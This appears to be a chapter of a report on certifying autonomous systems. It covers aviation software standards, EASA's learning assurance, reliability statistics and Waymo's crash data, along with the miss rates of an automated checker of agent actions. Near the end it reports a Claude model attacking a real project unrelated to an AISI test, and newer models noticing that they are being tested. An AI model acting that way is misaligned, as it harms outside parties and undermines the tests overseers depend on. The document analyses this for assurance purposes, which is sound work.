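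This reply works if someone can also override or stop the system during the operation. If nobody can, as at Level 3B, people supervise the programme of flights but cannot reverse a decision on a particular flight, and this does not seem to meet the article's wording. EASA may still be able to allow it, since aviation law only has to take the article into account. It would be clearer to say that delegated oversight replaces human oversight, and to ask for evidence that the replacement is at least as good.

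Software could well be better than people at catching an agent's dangerous actions. Anthropic's automated check, which reviews an agent's actions and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did no worse late in a session. A developer can also correct software and test it again. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands.

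Having a person review the commands that the check allowed would have added little. The testers refused only six of those 116 commands, about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. Six is a small number, but the result suggests that the commands the software missed were also harder for people. An applicant therefore can't just multiply the two miss rates to work out how often both would miss. The same caution applies to two pieces of software, especially if they learned from similar data.

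The people responsible for an automated reviewer also need some control over it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that in commercial agents, the only alternative to asking the user is often to have a language model review the actions, and that users may have little or no control over this reviewer. Anthropic now lets users add rules for actions the reviewer must never approve, which gives users at least part of the role that Article 14 describes.

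Delegating oversight to a second system can make certification easier if that system only enforces fixed limits, such as height, fuel and distance from other aircraft. It can then be much simpler than the planner, and an authority can examine it as conventional equipment. If it has to judge whether a plan serves the goal, it needs much of the same understanding as the planner, and the authority must certify its judgement too. Delegation still helps somewhat, because accepting or rejecting a plan is a narrower job than producing one, and engineers can test it on thousands of recorded plans. A monitor for the stock drone's corridor and battery would be fairly easy to approve, but it would not have prevented the shortage.

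## Tracing behaviour to requirements, and what replaces tracing for learned systems

A monitor that keeps a drone inside its corridor is fairly easy to approve because an engineer can point to the code that enforces each limit and to the requirement behind that code. Conventional software standards depend on this kind of tracing. Failure statistics don't help, because they omit design mistakes that nobody has triggered yet. The standards therefore prescribe how developers work, assuming that a team that checks each step against the previous one will leave few mistakes.

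### One requirement, from the cockpit to the code

Take a warning that sounds when an aircraft is about to land with its wheels up. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The aircraft's designers write a system requirement: the aircraft must warn the crew if they are about to land with the wheels up.
2. Software engineers turn it into a software requirement with numbers. If the height is below 500 feet, the airspeed is below 160 knots and any wheel is not locked down, the warning must sound within half a second.
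3. They break this into low-level requirements, which tell the programmer which sensor to read, how often to read it and what to do if it fails.
4. The programmer writes the code. The central line might be `if (height < 500 && speed < 160 && !gear_locked) warn();`
5. Testers write tests from the requirements, not from the code, and run them.
6. A tool records which parts of the code the tests exercised. Engineers call this structural coverage.

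At each step the team records links in both directions, so an assessor can trace from the system requirement to the code or from the code back to the requirement.

How much coverage the team needs depends on the assurance level. One test that sounds the warning would run every statement in this example. A second test that leaves it silent would make the decision come out both ways. The strictest criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself:

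| Test | Below 500 feet | Below 160 knots | A wheel not locked | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sounds |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Silent |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Silent |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Silent |

Three conditions need four tests here, while trying every combination would take 2³ = 8. A similar line with ten conditions would need 11 tests instead of 1,024.

Coverage also reveals code that has no requirement. Suppose the programmer added a line that mutes the warning when a maintenance switch is on, to avoid the noise during bench tests. No requirement mentions the switch, so no test turns it on, and the tool reports that the line never ran. The team then has to work out whether to add a missing test, add a missing requirement, or delete the line.

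The number of objectives that a team must meet rises with the assurance level, as does the number that someone other than the developer must check:

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives | With independent checks | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
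| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |

The number of objectives increases most from Level D to Level C. At Level D, the team tests the software against its requirements but doesn't have to trace individual lines of code.

None of this produces a failure rate, even at Level A, or shows that the requirement was right. If a flap failure forces the crew to approach at 170 knots, the gear warning will stay silent, as its requirement specifies. Autoland's false message about the pilots may well have traced perfectly to a requirement too.

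IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, works in a similar way. Each of its four safety integrity levels has a target failure rate for hardware. For software, the standard mostly has tables of techniques, graded by how strongly it recommends each one at each level. A team has to justify skipping a highly recommended technique. The 2010 edition barely covers AI, though it advises against using AI to correct faults at the second level and above. A separate standard on functional safety and AI, ISO 22440, was still a draft in June 2026, according to ELISA's workshop slides, *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026).

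### Where a learned component breaks the chain

In 2019 SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021) contains the committee's statement of concerns and reviews existing standards for compatibility with machine learning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the committee concluded traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own.

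A runway detector, for example, may use a neural network that receives a camera image and returns the positions of the runway's four corners. The team can still write the system requirement and the software requirement, including how accurate the corners must be. At the third step, however, nobody can write low-level requirements that specify for a programmer how to recognise a runway from its pixels, which is usually why the team chose machine learning.

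Training might leave the network with five million numerical weights, none of which implements "find the runway when it is wet". The code that uses the weights is mostly multiplication and addition, and every line of it can be traced to a requirement. Even if a team developed that code to Level A and it ran without error, it could still calculate the wrong answer.

Coverage also stops being useful. Every image passes through the same calculations, so a single test case can reach 100%, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. The check for code without a requirement fails for the same reason. If the training photographs all showed runways surrounded by dry yellow grass, the network may have learned to look for the grass. Like the programmer's forgotten mute switch, this behaviour traces to no requirement, but there is no unused line for a tool to report.

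### Checking the data and the training

EASA replaces tracing with learning assurance. The applicant has to show, with confidence that suits the risk, that it found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the model meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust. EASA keeps the requirements-based approach for the system as a whole and changes it only for the layers of the design that depend on learning.

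Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side to the code and tests coming back up the right. EASA's version has a second V and so looks like a W. For the runway detector, the first V would cover:

- writing requirements for the AI/ML constituent, which is EASA's name for the model together with the conventional software that prepares its input and processes its output
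- defining the operating domain and the data needed to cover it
- collecting, labelling and checking the data
- training the model and testing it on data it has not seen

The second V covers putting the model on the aircraft. Developers train a network on powerful machines, then convert it to run on a much smaller computer, perhaps by rounding its weights. They must show that the conversion did not make the model worse, then test the model again as part of the system. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect DO-178C to apply unchanged to the software at this stage, although only tests of the integrated system can show whether the installed model matches the trained one.

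In a learned system, requirements for the data serve many of the purposes that low-level requirements served. Suppose the detector's operating domain includes three kinds of light, three ranges of visibility, three runway surfaces, four patterns of markings and five distances. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 540 combinations. A company with 54,000 images has an average of 100 for each combination, but if it did most of its flying in southern France in summer, its data may be incomplete, with thousands of images of dry runways at noon and none of snowy runways at dusk.

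Filling every gap with 100 images would make the data complete but not representative, because aircraft land on dry runways much more often than on snowy ones. A team may need one set of data for finding weak spots and another for estimating performance in service. The labels also need checking, because if the people marking the corners mistake a painted line for the end of the runway, the network will learn the mistake and the test will count it as correct.

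EASA also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model could do on new data than in testing. One simple limit, which follows from a result in statistics called Hoeffding's inequality, is:

*true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)*

Here *n* is the number of independent test images and *δ* is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. If the detector fails on 0.5% of 10,000 images and *δ* is 1%, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points, so the true error rate should be no more than about 2%.

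The formula assumes that the test images are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the detector will encounter in service. Both assumptions can easily fail. If the 10,000 images are video frames from 20 landings, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and the test may provide little more information than 20 independent images would. With *n* = 20, the formula gives a margin of 34 points.

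A robust system's answer should not change much under smaller changes, such as glare, a dirty lens or a slight tilt of the camera. Testers can try thousands of these, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that no finite set of tests can establish correct behaviour across a large input space. It describes formal verification as one response, starting with Reluplex, a solver that researchers used to check ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each of those networks took five numbers as input, while an image from an ordinary camera has millions.

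### The operating domain as a stand-in

Nobody can trace the detector's behaviour to a requirement, so the applicant traces it to declared conditions. mefby reports that EASA's draft third issue calls the operating domain a "proxy" for traceability.

The difference affects how failures are investigated. If the gear warning fails to sound at 170 knots, an investigator can trace the code back to the requirement and find the mistake. If the detector misses a runway, the investigator can compare the conditions at the time, such as a wet surface, fading light and three kilometres of visibility, with the domain. If the conditions were outside the domain, the detector should not have been in use, and the investigator can look for what allowed it to run. If they were inside, the miss may fall within the 2% error rate that the approval allowed, or it may come from a gap in the data, and the investigator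 can't determine which from the domain alone.

The operating domain therefore marks where the evidence applies but does not explain any particular output. That may be enough for a component with a narrow job and a backup.

It also helps only if the domain includes the conditions that matter. If the domain leaves out the colour of the grass, a landing beside green grass counts as inside it even though the detector was never trained on one. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from a more detailed operational design domain for the learned part, which could include the angle of the sun and the state of the lens. But Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, find that EASA gives little guidance on how to derive these domains or maintain traceability from them to the network.

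### How critical a learned component may be

EASA doesn't yet accept these methods for the most critical functions. Under the second issue of its concept paper, it will at first allow supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only in constituents with no item at Level A or B. It will allow unsupervised learning, which has no labels, only at Level D. EASA cites limited operational experience and a lack of methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

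In conventional design, two independent items that back each other up can sometimes each have a lower level than the function they perform together. EASA does not allow this for items within an AI/ML constituent, so an applicant presumably could not get around the limit by pairing two Level C networks inside one constituent to perform a Level B function.

The third issue may loosen this slightly. EASA's announcement of the draft does not mention the bar on Levels A and B, and mefby's summary of its opening chapters reports no change to it. The summary does describe a new allowance for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. With approval from a special EASA board, such a system's required level could drop by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures. If EASA keeps the bar and adopts the allowance, a function normally at Level B might drop to C and so be allowed to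 use a learned component. For now, applicants would be wise to plan around the limits in the second issue.

The American regulator, the FAA, is cautious in a different way and prefers to learn from individual projects. One of the first was a Collins Aerospace neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, say the company chose this function because it was only Level D, which let both sides concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. The FAA agreed on how Collins would show compliance but did not relax the requirements because the network was just one part of the software.

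EASA's proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, cover only Levels 1 and 2. They apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, and leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. The trade site Unmanned Airspace said the second proposal, for individual areas of aviation, was due in 2026, but it had not appeared when AVweb reported on the work in September.

The accompanying industry standard, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983, is also late. A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing it to do for machine learning what DO-178C did for conventional software. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. The target is now 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists the standard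 as a draft.

The first edition will cover models that learn from labelled data before installation and do not change afterwards. For aircraft, it will go up to Level C, the same limit EASA sets. For ground systems, such as air traffic control, the 2025 draft went one grade higher than EASA's second issue allows, so EASA could still reject a system that follows the standard. Reinforcement learning is left for a later edition. In June 2027, the committee plans to publish an analysis of what is missing for it.

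Bezzecchi and colleagues report a more basic objection from the FAA, that the draft emphasises how developers build a model over how the finished model behaves. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the deployed model, including its precision, expected error and sensitivity to small changes in input, and then show that the model meets them. This seems right for learned components. A careful process is good evidence for conventional code because reviewers can inspect the result of every step, but a careful team can still train a network that relies on the wrong cue, such as yellow grass. The FAA's measurements still depend on test data, which an assessor can trust only after examining how the team collected and labelled them.

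### A planner has no answer key

Both approaches assume that someone can say what the right output is. For the runway detector this is easy, because a survey gives the runway's position and a program can calculate where its corners should appear in each image. Developers use these correct answers, or labels, to train the network, measure its accuracy and calculate the limit on its errors.

Some planning tasks also have labels. Collins's network replaces a slower algorithm, so engineers can compare its altitudes with the algorithm's. The ACAS Xu networks similarly reproduced a table of advice that a conventional program had computed in advance. Such comparisons show that the network copies the original planner faithfully, but they don't show that the planner's outputs were good.

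The stock drone has no single correct plan to copy. If the bank has six units and each of the four clinics gets at least one, the drone can divide the units in 10 ways and visit the clinics in 24 orders, which gives 240 plans before considering departure times. Suppose 60 of them would keep every clinic supplied. If the developers label only one as correct, the other 59 count as errors, and the drone's accuracy score mostly measures how closely it follows one dispatcher's habits.

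The developers could ask doctors to mark each plan as acceptable or not. But the doctors can mark a plan only after the drone produces it, so the team can't prepare a complete set of answers in advance, and the doctors will have to mark more plans for each new version of the planner.

Reinforcement learning replaces the label with a reward, a score for what happens after the system acts. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning, to this kind of training. AMLAS defines accurate data as data that match the truth, so a data requirement might be that at least three experts check each image of a skin lesion. Developers then use the data requirements to generate datasets. According to the paper, this step is "not directly applicable" to reinforcement learning, where the requirements are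 expected to cover the reward function too.

A reward can be precise and still wrong. If the drone earns a point for each clinic that has any blood at the end of the day, it can score full marks by leaving one unit at a clinic where a surgeon needed three. A test that uses the same reward will also give it full marks.

The gap remains even if the planner contains no machine learning. A team could write one by hand, with a requirement to return the lowest-cost plan that respects the drone's limits. Every line of code would trace to a requirement, coverage analysis would work as usual, and the software might reach Level A. This would be good evidence that the planner searches correctly, but no evidence that its costs rank the right clinic first.

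The team can still write requirements for the outcome, such as that no clinic with surgery booked falls below three units. Testers can simulate thousands of days and check any plan against this rule without deciding which plan was best. The rule is less helpful on a day when the clinics need eight units and the bank has six, because every plan fails and the rule can't rank them. The drone might also satisfy the rule by taking blood from a clinic with no surgery booked, just before an ambulance arrives there.

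Prohibited actions are easier to trace. A ban on leaving the corridor or starting a flight without enough battery can go into conventional code that blocks the planner's choice. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes this arrangement for vehicles, with a learned planner that proposes actions and a fixed filter that enforces the safety limits. It is hard to prove that each permitted action will leave another permitted action available, especially in situations unlike those in the vehicle's data. For example, a drone may set off with enough battery and then meet a headwind that leaves it unable to reach any approved landing place. Vague rules are also hard to enforce this way, because a programmer can't write "do not neglect a clinic" as code until someone decides what counts as neglect.

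Prohibitions can't make the drone do its job either, since a drone that stays on its pad all day violates none of them. Testing could have caught the plan that left a clinic without blood only if there had been a requirement about the outcome, and only if someone had written down beforehand that a clinic expecting surgery needs more blood than its current stock would suggest.

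## How much reliability testing can show

Suppose the developers write that rule about surgery, and the stock drone keeps every clinic supplied for 300 days in a row. This is encouraging, but a drone that fails once every few hundred days could easily have the same record. Before approving the drone, an authority needs to know how high its failure rate could still be.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

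Let *p* be the chance that the drone fails on any one day, and assume that the days are independent. The chance of *n* days without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, set this chance to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

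*p ≈ 3/n*

Statisticians' rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on a drone's failure rate at about 1%, or nearly four bad days a year, after 300 days without a failure. A drone with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the 300 days. The probability that this drone's failure rate is below 1% also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

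Under the rule, very safe systems need an enormous amount of testing. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion flight hours, so showing that a system meets it would take three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. The limit is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that if a critical system fails at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

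In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did the same calculation for driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove nonstop at 25 miles per hour. Other claims take longer to demonstrate:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
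|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than human drivers', if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

The mileage in the last row leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. If the cars were only 5% better than people, showing the difference would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars go on sale, at least for deaths and injuries.

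### Attempts to get by with less

In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, examined the main ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment they analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on fewer than one in a thousand after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the program would reach aviation's standard once they had removed 23 bugs. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

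Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, the program runs once a second, and the failures are independent. Two versions would fail together about once in 90 million hours. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance of failure could be as high as 1% an hour. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder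 than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. The stock drone seems to fit this exception because it makes only a few plans a day and could fly them in simulation, but testers must also determine whether each decision is right. Those 16 months would cover about 400 million decisions, which is more than doctors could check.

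According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety level, but also describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Using what was known before the test

An assessor who knows only that a system hasn't failed so far can't expect it to keep running without failure for much longer than it already has. Littlewood and Strigini show that after 1,000 hours without a failure, the assessor should give the system an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The assessor needs other evidence to justify more confidence.

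A good development process provides some assurance that a product is reliable, but less than one might hope. Even if a company's methods have produced ten sufficiently reliable products out of ten, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, that the next product won't be reliable enough.

Bayesian inference combines earlier evidence with test results. It normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing begins. Nobody has such detailed beliefs about a new car, and choosing a convenient curve adds assumptions that the evidence does not support. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a limited statement from the assessor, such as being 90% confident that the car meets its design target. It then finds which of the distributions consistent with that statement is least favourable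 to the safety claim.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to Kalra and Paddock's example. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that a car causes a hundred times fewer deaths per mile than human drivers do. The least favourable distribution puts that 90% exactly at the target and the remaining 10% just above the human rate, where a bad car is hard to tell from an acceptable one. The odds that the car is acceptable start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, and the number of miles needed is:

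*n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million*

Here *p* is the human death rate per mile and *ε* is the target, a hundredth of *p*. The prior evidence has reduced the required testing by three-quarters. But if the assessor is only 10% confident, the method requires 476 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

The reduction in testing is therefore only as well justified as the 90% figure, since a developer who is merely optimistic could put the same number into the formula. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem could justify the figure, because engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods even if the rest of the car relies on machine learning.

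The method quickly loses its advantage when failures occur. After 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles to support a claim that the death rate is 20% lower than people's, even with the 90% prior. That is 16 times as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's approach requires.

The records also need enough detail to distinguish different kinds of failure. A monitor that decides when a car should brake can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that records which don't distinguish these failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Sorting the failures takes work, because if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise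 to find out whether braking was necessary.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has come closer than Kalra and Paddock might have expected. Its cars receive an address and choose their own manoeuvres, so they act on a goal, though a narrow one. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

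Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or 841 fewer. It also calculates that they were in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about three where human drivers would have had 58. The reduction in injury crashes was 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for front-to-rear collisions.

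Waymo compares the crash reports it must file with the US road safety regulator against police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because busy districts tend to have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because the regulator estimates that about 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would still be roughly 74%. Crashes count whether or not the Waymo car was at fault.

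The company is assessing its own product, but it publishes the underlying data, and its method has passed peer review. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five cities gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' reliance on urban roads mapped in advance. Still, these details seem unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in injuries, so the evidence is strong for injury crashes on these streets.

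The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths on average. Even driving that far without a death would fall just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that the cars' death rate was no higher than the national one. With one death, about 435 million miles would be required to show this. The national rate also includes freeways and motorcycles, so it is an imperfect benchmark for taxis on city streets. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes and doesn't report them separately.

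Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened if its software had replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids some common human mistakes, but crashes between human drivers can't reveal deadly mistakes that only software would make.

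The 271 million miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the data by version would weaken each comparison, and it relies on a separate safety process to approve each release. The record is therefore better evidence about the service over several years than about the version in use today.

### When the goals are open-ended

All these calculations assume that a system and the way people use it stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini noted in a message that appears in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). This is roughly true for Waymo, because almost every passenger wants a ride to an address, but much less true for a household robot that will attempt whatever its owner asks.

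A long job gives a robot many chances to fail. If tidying a kitchen takes 50 steps, and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time but can't recover from a mistake, it finishes only about 61% of its jobs correctly (0.99⁵⁰). To finish 99% of them correctly, it could get only about one step in 5,000 wrong, and demonstrating that would take about 15,000 steps without a mistake. A robot that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better. But if it misunderstands the job at the start, it might carry out all 50 steps perfectly and still do the wrong thing, such as throwing away a hearing aid.

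The supplier also doesn't know which jobs owners will request. Suppose the robot fails once in 10,000 jobs with dishes but once in 50 with medicines. If medicines make up 1% of the test jobs, the robot will average about three failures per 10,000 jobs. If they make up 20% of the jobs, as they might in the home of someone who is ill, the same robot will average about 41. Littlewood and Strigini warned that software can be much less reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. Waymo can partly correct for its mix of streets because police record crashes by location, but no comparable records exist for kitchens.

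Testing each kind of job separately would help, as long as the supplier can list them. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 for each of the eight tasks in the kitchen example, the supplier would need 3,000 trials of each without a failure, or 24,000 in total. These trials would not measure the failure rate on any task outside those eight.

Robots that run the same model may also fail together. Suppose 10,000 robots each tidy one kitchen a day and average one failure per 10,000 jobs. If the failures are independent, about one robot fails each day, and the supplier can learn from it. But the model might have a single blind spot, such as not recognising a recall of contaminated food, that causes all 10,000 to fail on the same day once every 27 years. The average failure rate would be the same, but the supplier could easily see a year of 3.65 million jobs without a failure. For failures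 that depend on the day, that year contains only 365 independent trials, so the supplier can't use the rule of three to exclude a fleet-wide failure about every four months. Having several copies of the model vote would not help, because they would share the blind spot.

Finally, updates can make old evidence obsolete. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software, and that each new version of a driverless car needs some testing on the road. Even a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. If a supplier has 1,000 robots that each do ten jobs a day, and updates them monthly, each version will complete about 300,000 jobs. Even if no job fails, that record can't show that the failure rate is below about one in 100,000.

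Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence an assessor can keep. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles without a death, and its developer then updates it. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, that version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the first version needed. The number is so high because the earlier evidence is about the old version, and 80% confidence is a weak reason to apply it to the new one. The same figures apply if an unchanged car moves to another city.

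### Software agents beside these targets

Software agents have the most open-ended goals, and their published success rates are far lower than aviation's. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate also depended on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. An agent's average success rate could therefore change a lot just because people gave it different tasks.

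Reliability results also depend on how evaluators count successes. The Rundown AI pointed out that the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report, from September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. An authority would want to count an uncertain outcome as a possible failure.

| System | Event | Rate |
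|---|---|---|
| Critical aircraft function (target) | Catastrophic failure | 1 per billion flight hours |
| American drivers, 2013 | Death | 1 per 92 million miles |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Crash with serious injury or death | About 1 per 90 million miles |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Crash with any injury | About 1 per 1.5 million miles |
| OpenAI's agents, October 2026 (reported in November) | Research task of two to four hours not completed unaided | About 1 in 2 |

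The last row measures usefulness more than safety. Most failed research tasks probably only waste someone's afternoon, while an agent can leak customer records in the course of completing a task. An authority would need to know how often agents take harmful actions, which completion rates don't measure.

Another common measure is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours in 2025, and newer models have gone well beyond that.

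A 50% horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, can sound more reassuring than it should. If an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and the same chance of failing in each minute of work, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about seven minutes, and 99.9% reliable only on tasks of up to about 42 seconds. Real agents may not follow this pattern, because some long tasks are easy and agents can correct mistakes, but a 50% horizon is still a poor guide to which tasks an agent can complete with 99.9% reliability.

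There are also too few long tasks to test high reliability directly. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update of its method, includes 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. An agent that completed all 31 could still fail about 9% of similar tasks. Showing a lower failure rate takes more trials, so better agents do not solve this problem.

### When a system can recognise a test

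Testing is informative only if the system behaves in tests as it would in service. The landing-gear warning can't detect whether it is being tested, but a language-model agent sometimes can. If the agent behaves better when it recognises a test, a long run of tests without a failure may be weak evidence of how it will behave for customers.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, one of Anthropic's Claude models attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. The institute said no harm resulted. The institute and Anthropic later replayed the incident with several models and published their findings in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* respectively. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were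 being tested. The two organisations differed on whether this awareness explained the better behaviour.

The institute also found that telling the original model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less. For that model, at least, believing the danger was real was not enough to prevent the attack. The newer models might respond differently to the same information, so this result doesn't settle why they behaved better.

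The disagreement greatly affects how much a clean record can show. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 trials without a harmful action, which normally gives an upper limit of 0.1% on its rate of harmful actions. If it recognised 90% of the trials as tests and might have behaved differently otherwise, only 300 count, and the limit rises to 1%. If it recognised all of them, the record gives no limit. An applicant could report how often the agent mentioned being tested and count only the remaining trials. But an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the remaining trials could still include some that it recognised.

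## Checking how the system chooses, and limiting what it can do

If an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will provide little evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Engineers can get evidence in two other ways without trying every behaviour. They can examine how the system makes decisions and prove that it never makes certain choices, or they can leave the planner unverified and add a simpler device that takes over before the planner can do harm.

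### Beliefs, goals and plans

Proving something about a system's choices is much easier if its reasons are written down in a form that people and tools can read. Researchers often build such software as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are stored statements about the world, which may be wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. A programmer also supplies a library of plans. Each plan lists the goal it serves, the beliefs the agent must have to use it, and the steps to take. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to eat. If it believes that it has money but no food, its plan is to go to a shop, buy food, go home, eat, and record that it has eaten.

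In an unmanned aircraft, the agent would choose a destination or respond to a fault, and a conventional autopilot would do the flying. This division keeps the number of cases manageable. The autopilot handles speeds and angles that vary continuously, while the agent may receive only yes-or-no facts, such as whether fuel is low. Ten such facts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

A program called a model checker can go through every possible run of the system. Wherever a message might or might not arrive, the checker splits the run into two branches and follows both. On every branch it tests a requirement written in formal logic, for example that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance to taxi. If a branch breaks the requirement, the checker returns the sequence of events that led to the failure, so engineers can replay it. If no branch breaks it, the requirement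 holds in every run, including runs that no tester would have thought of.

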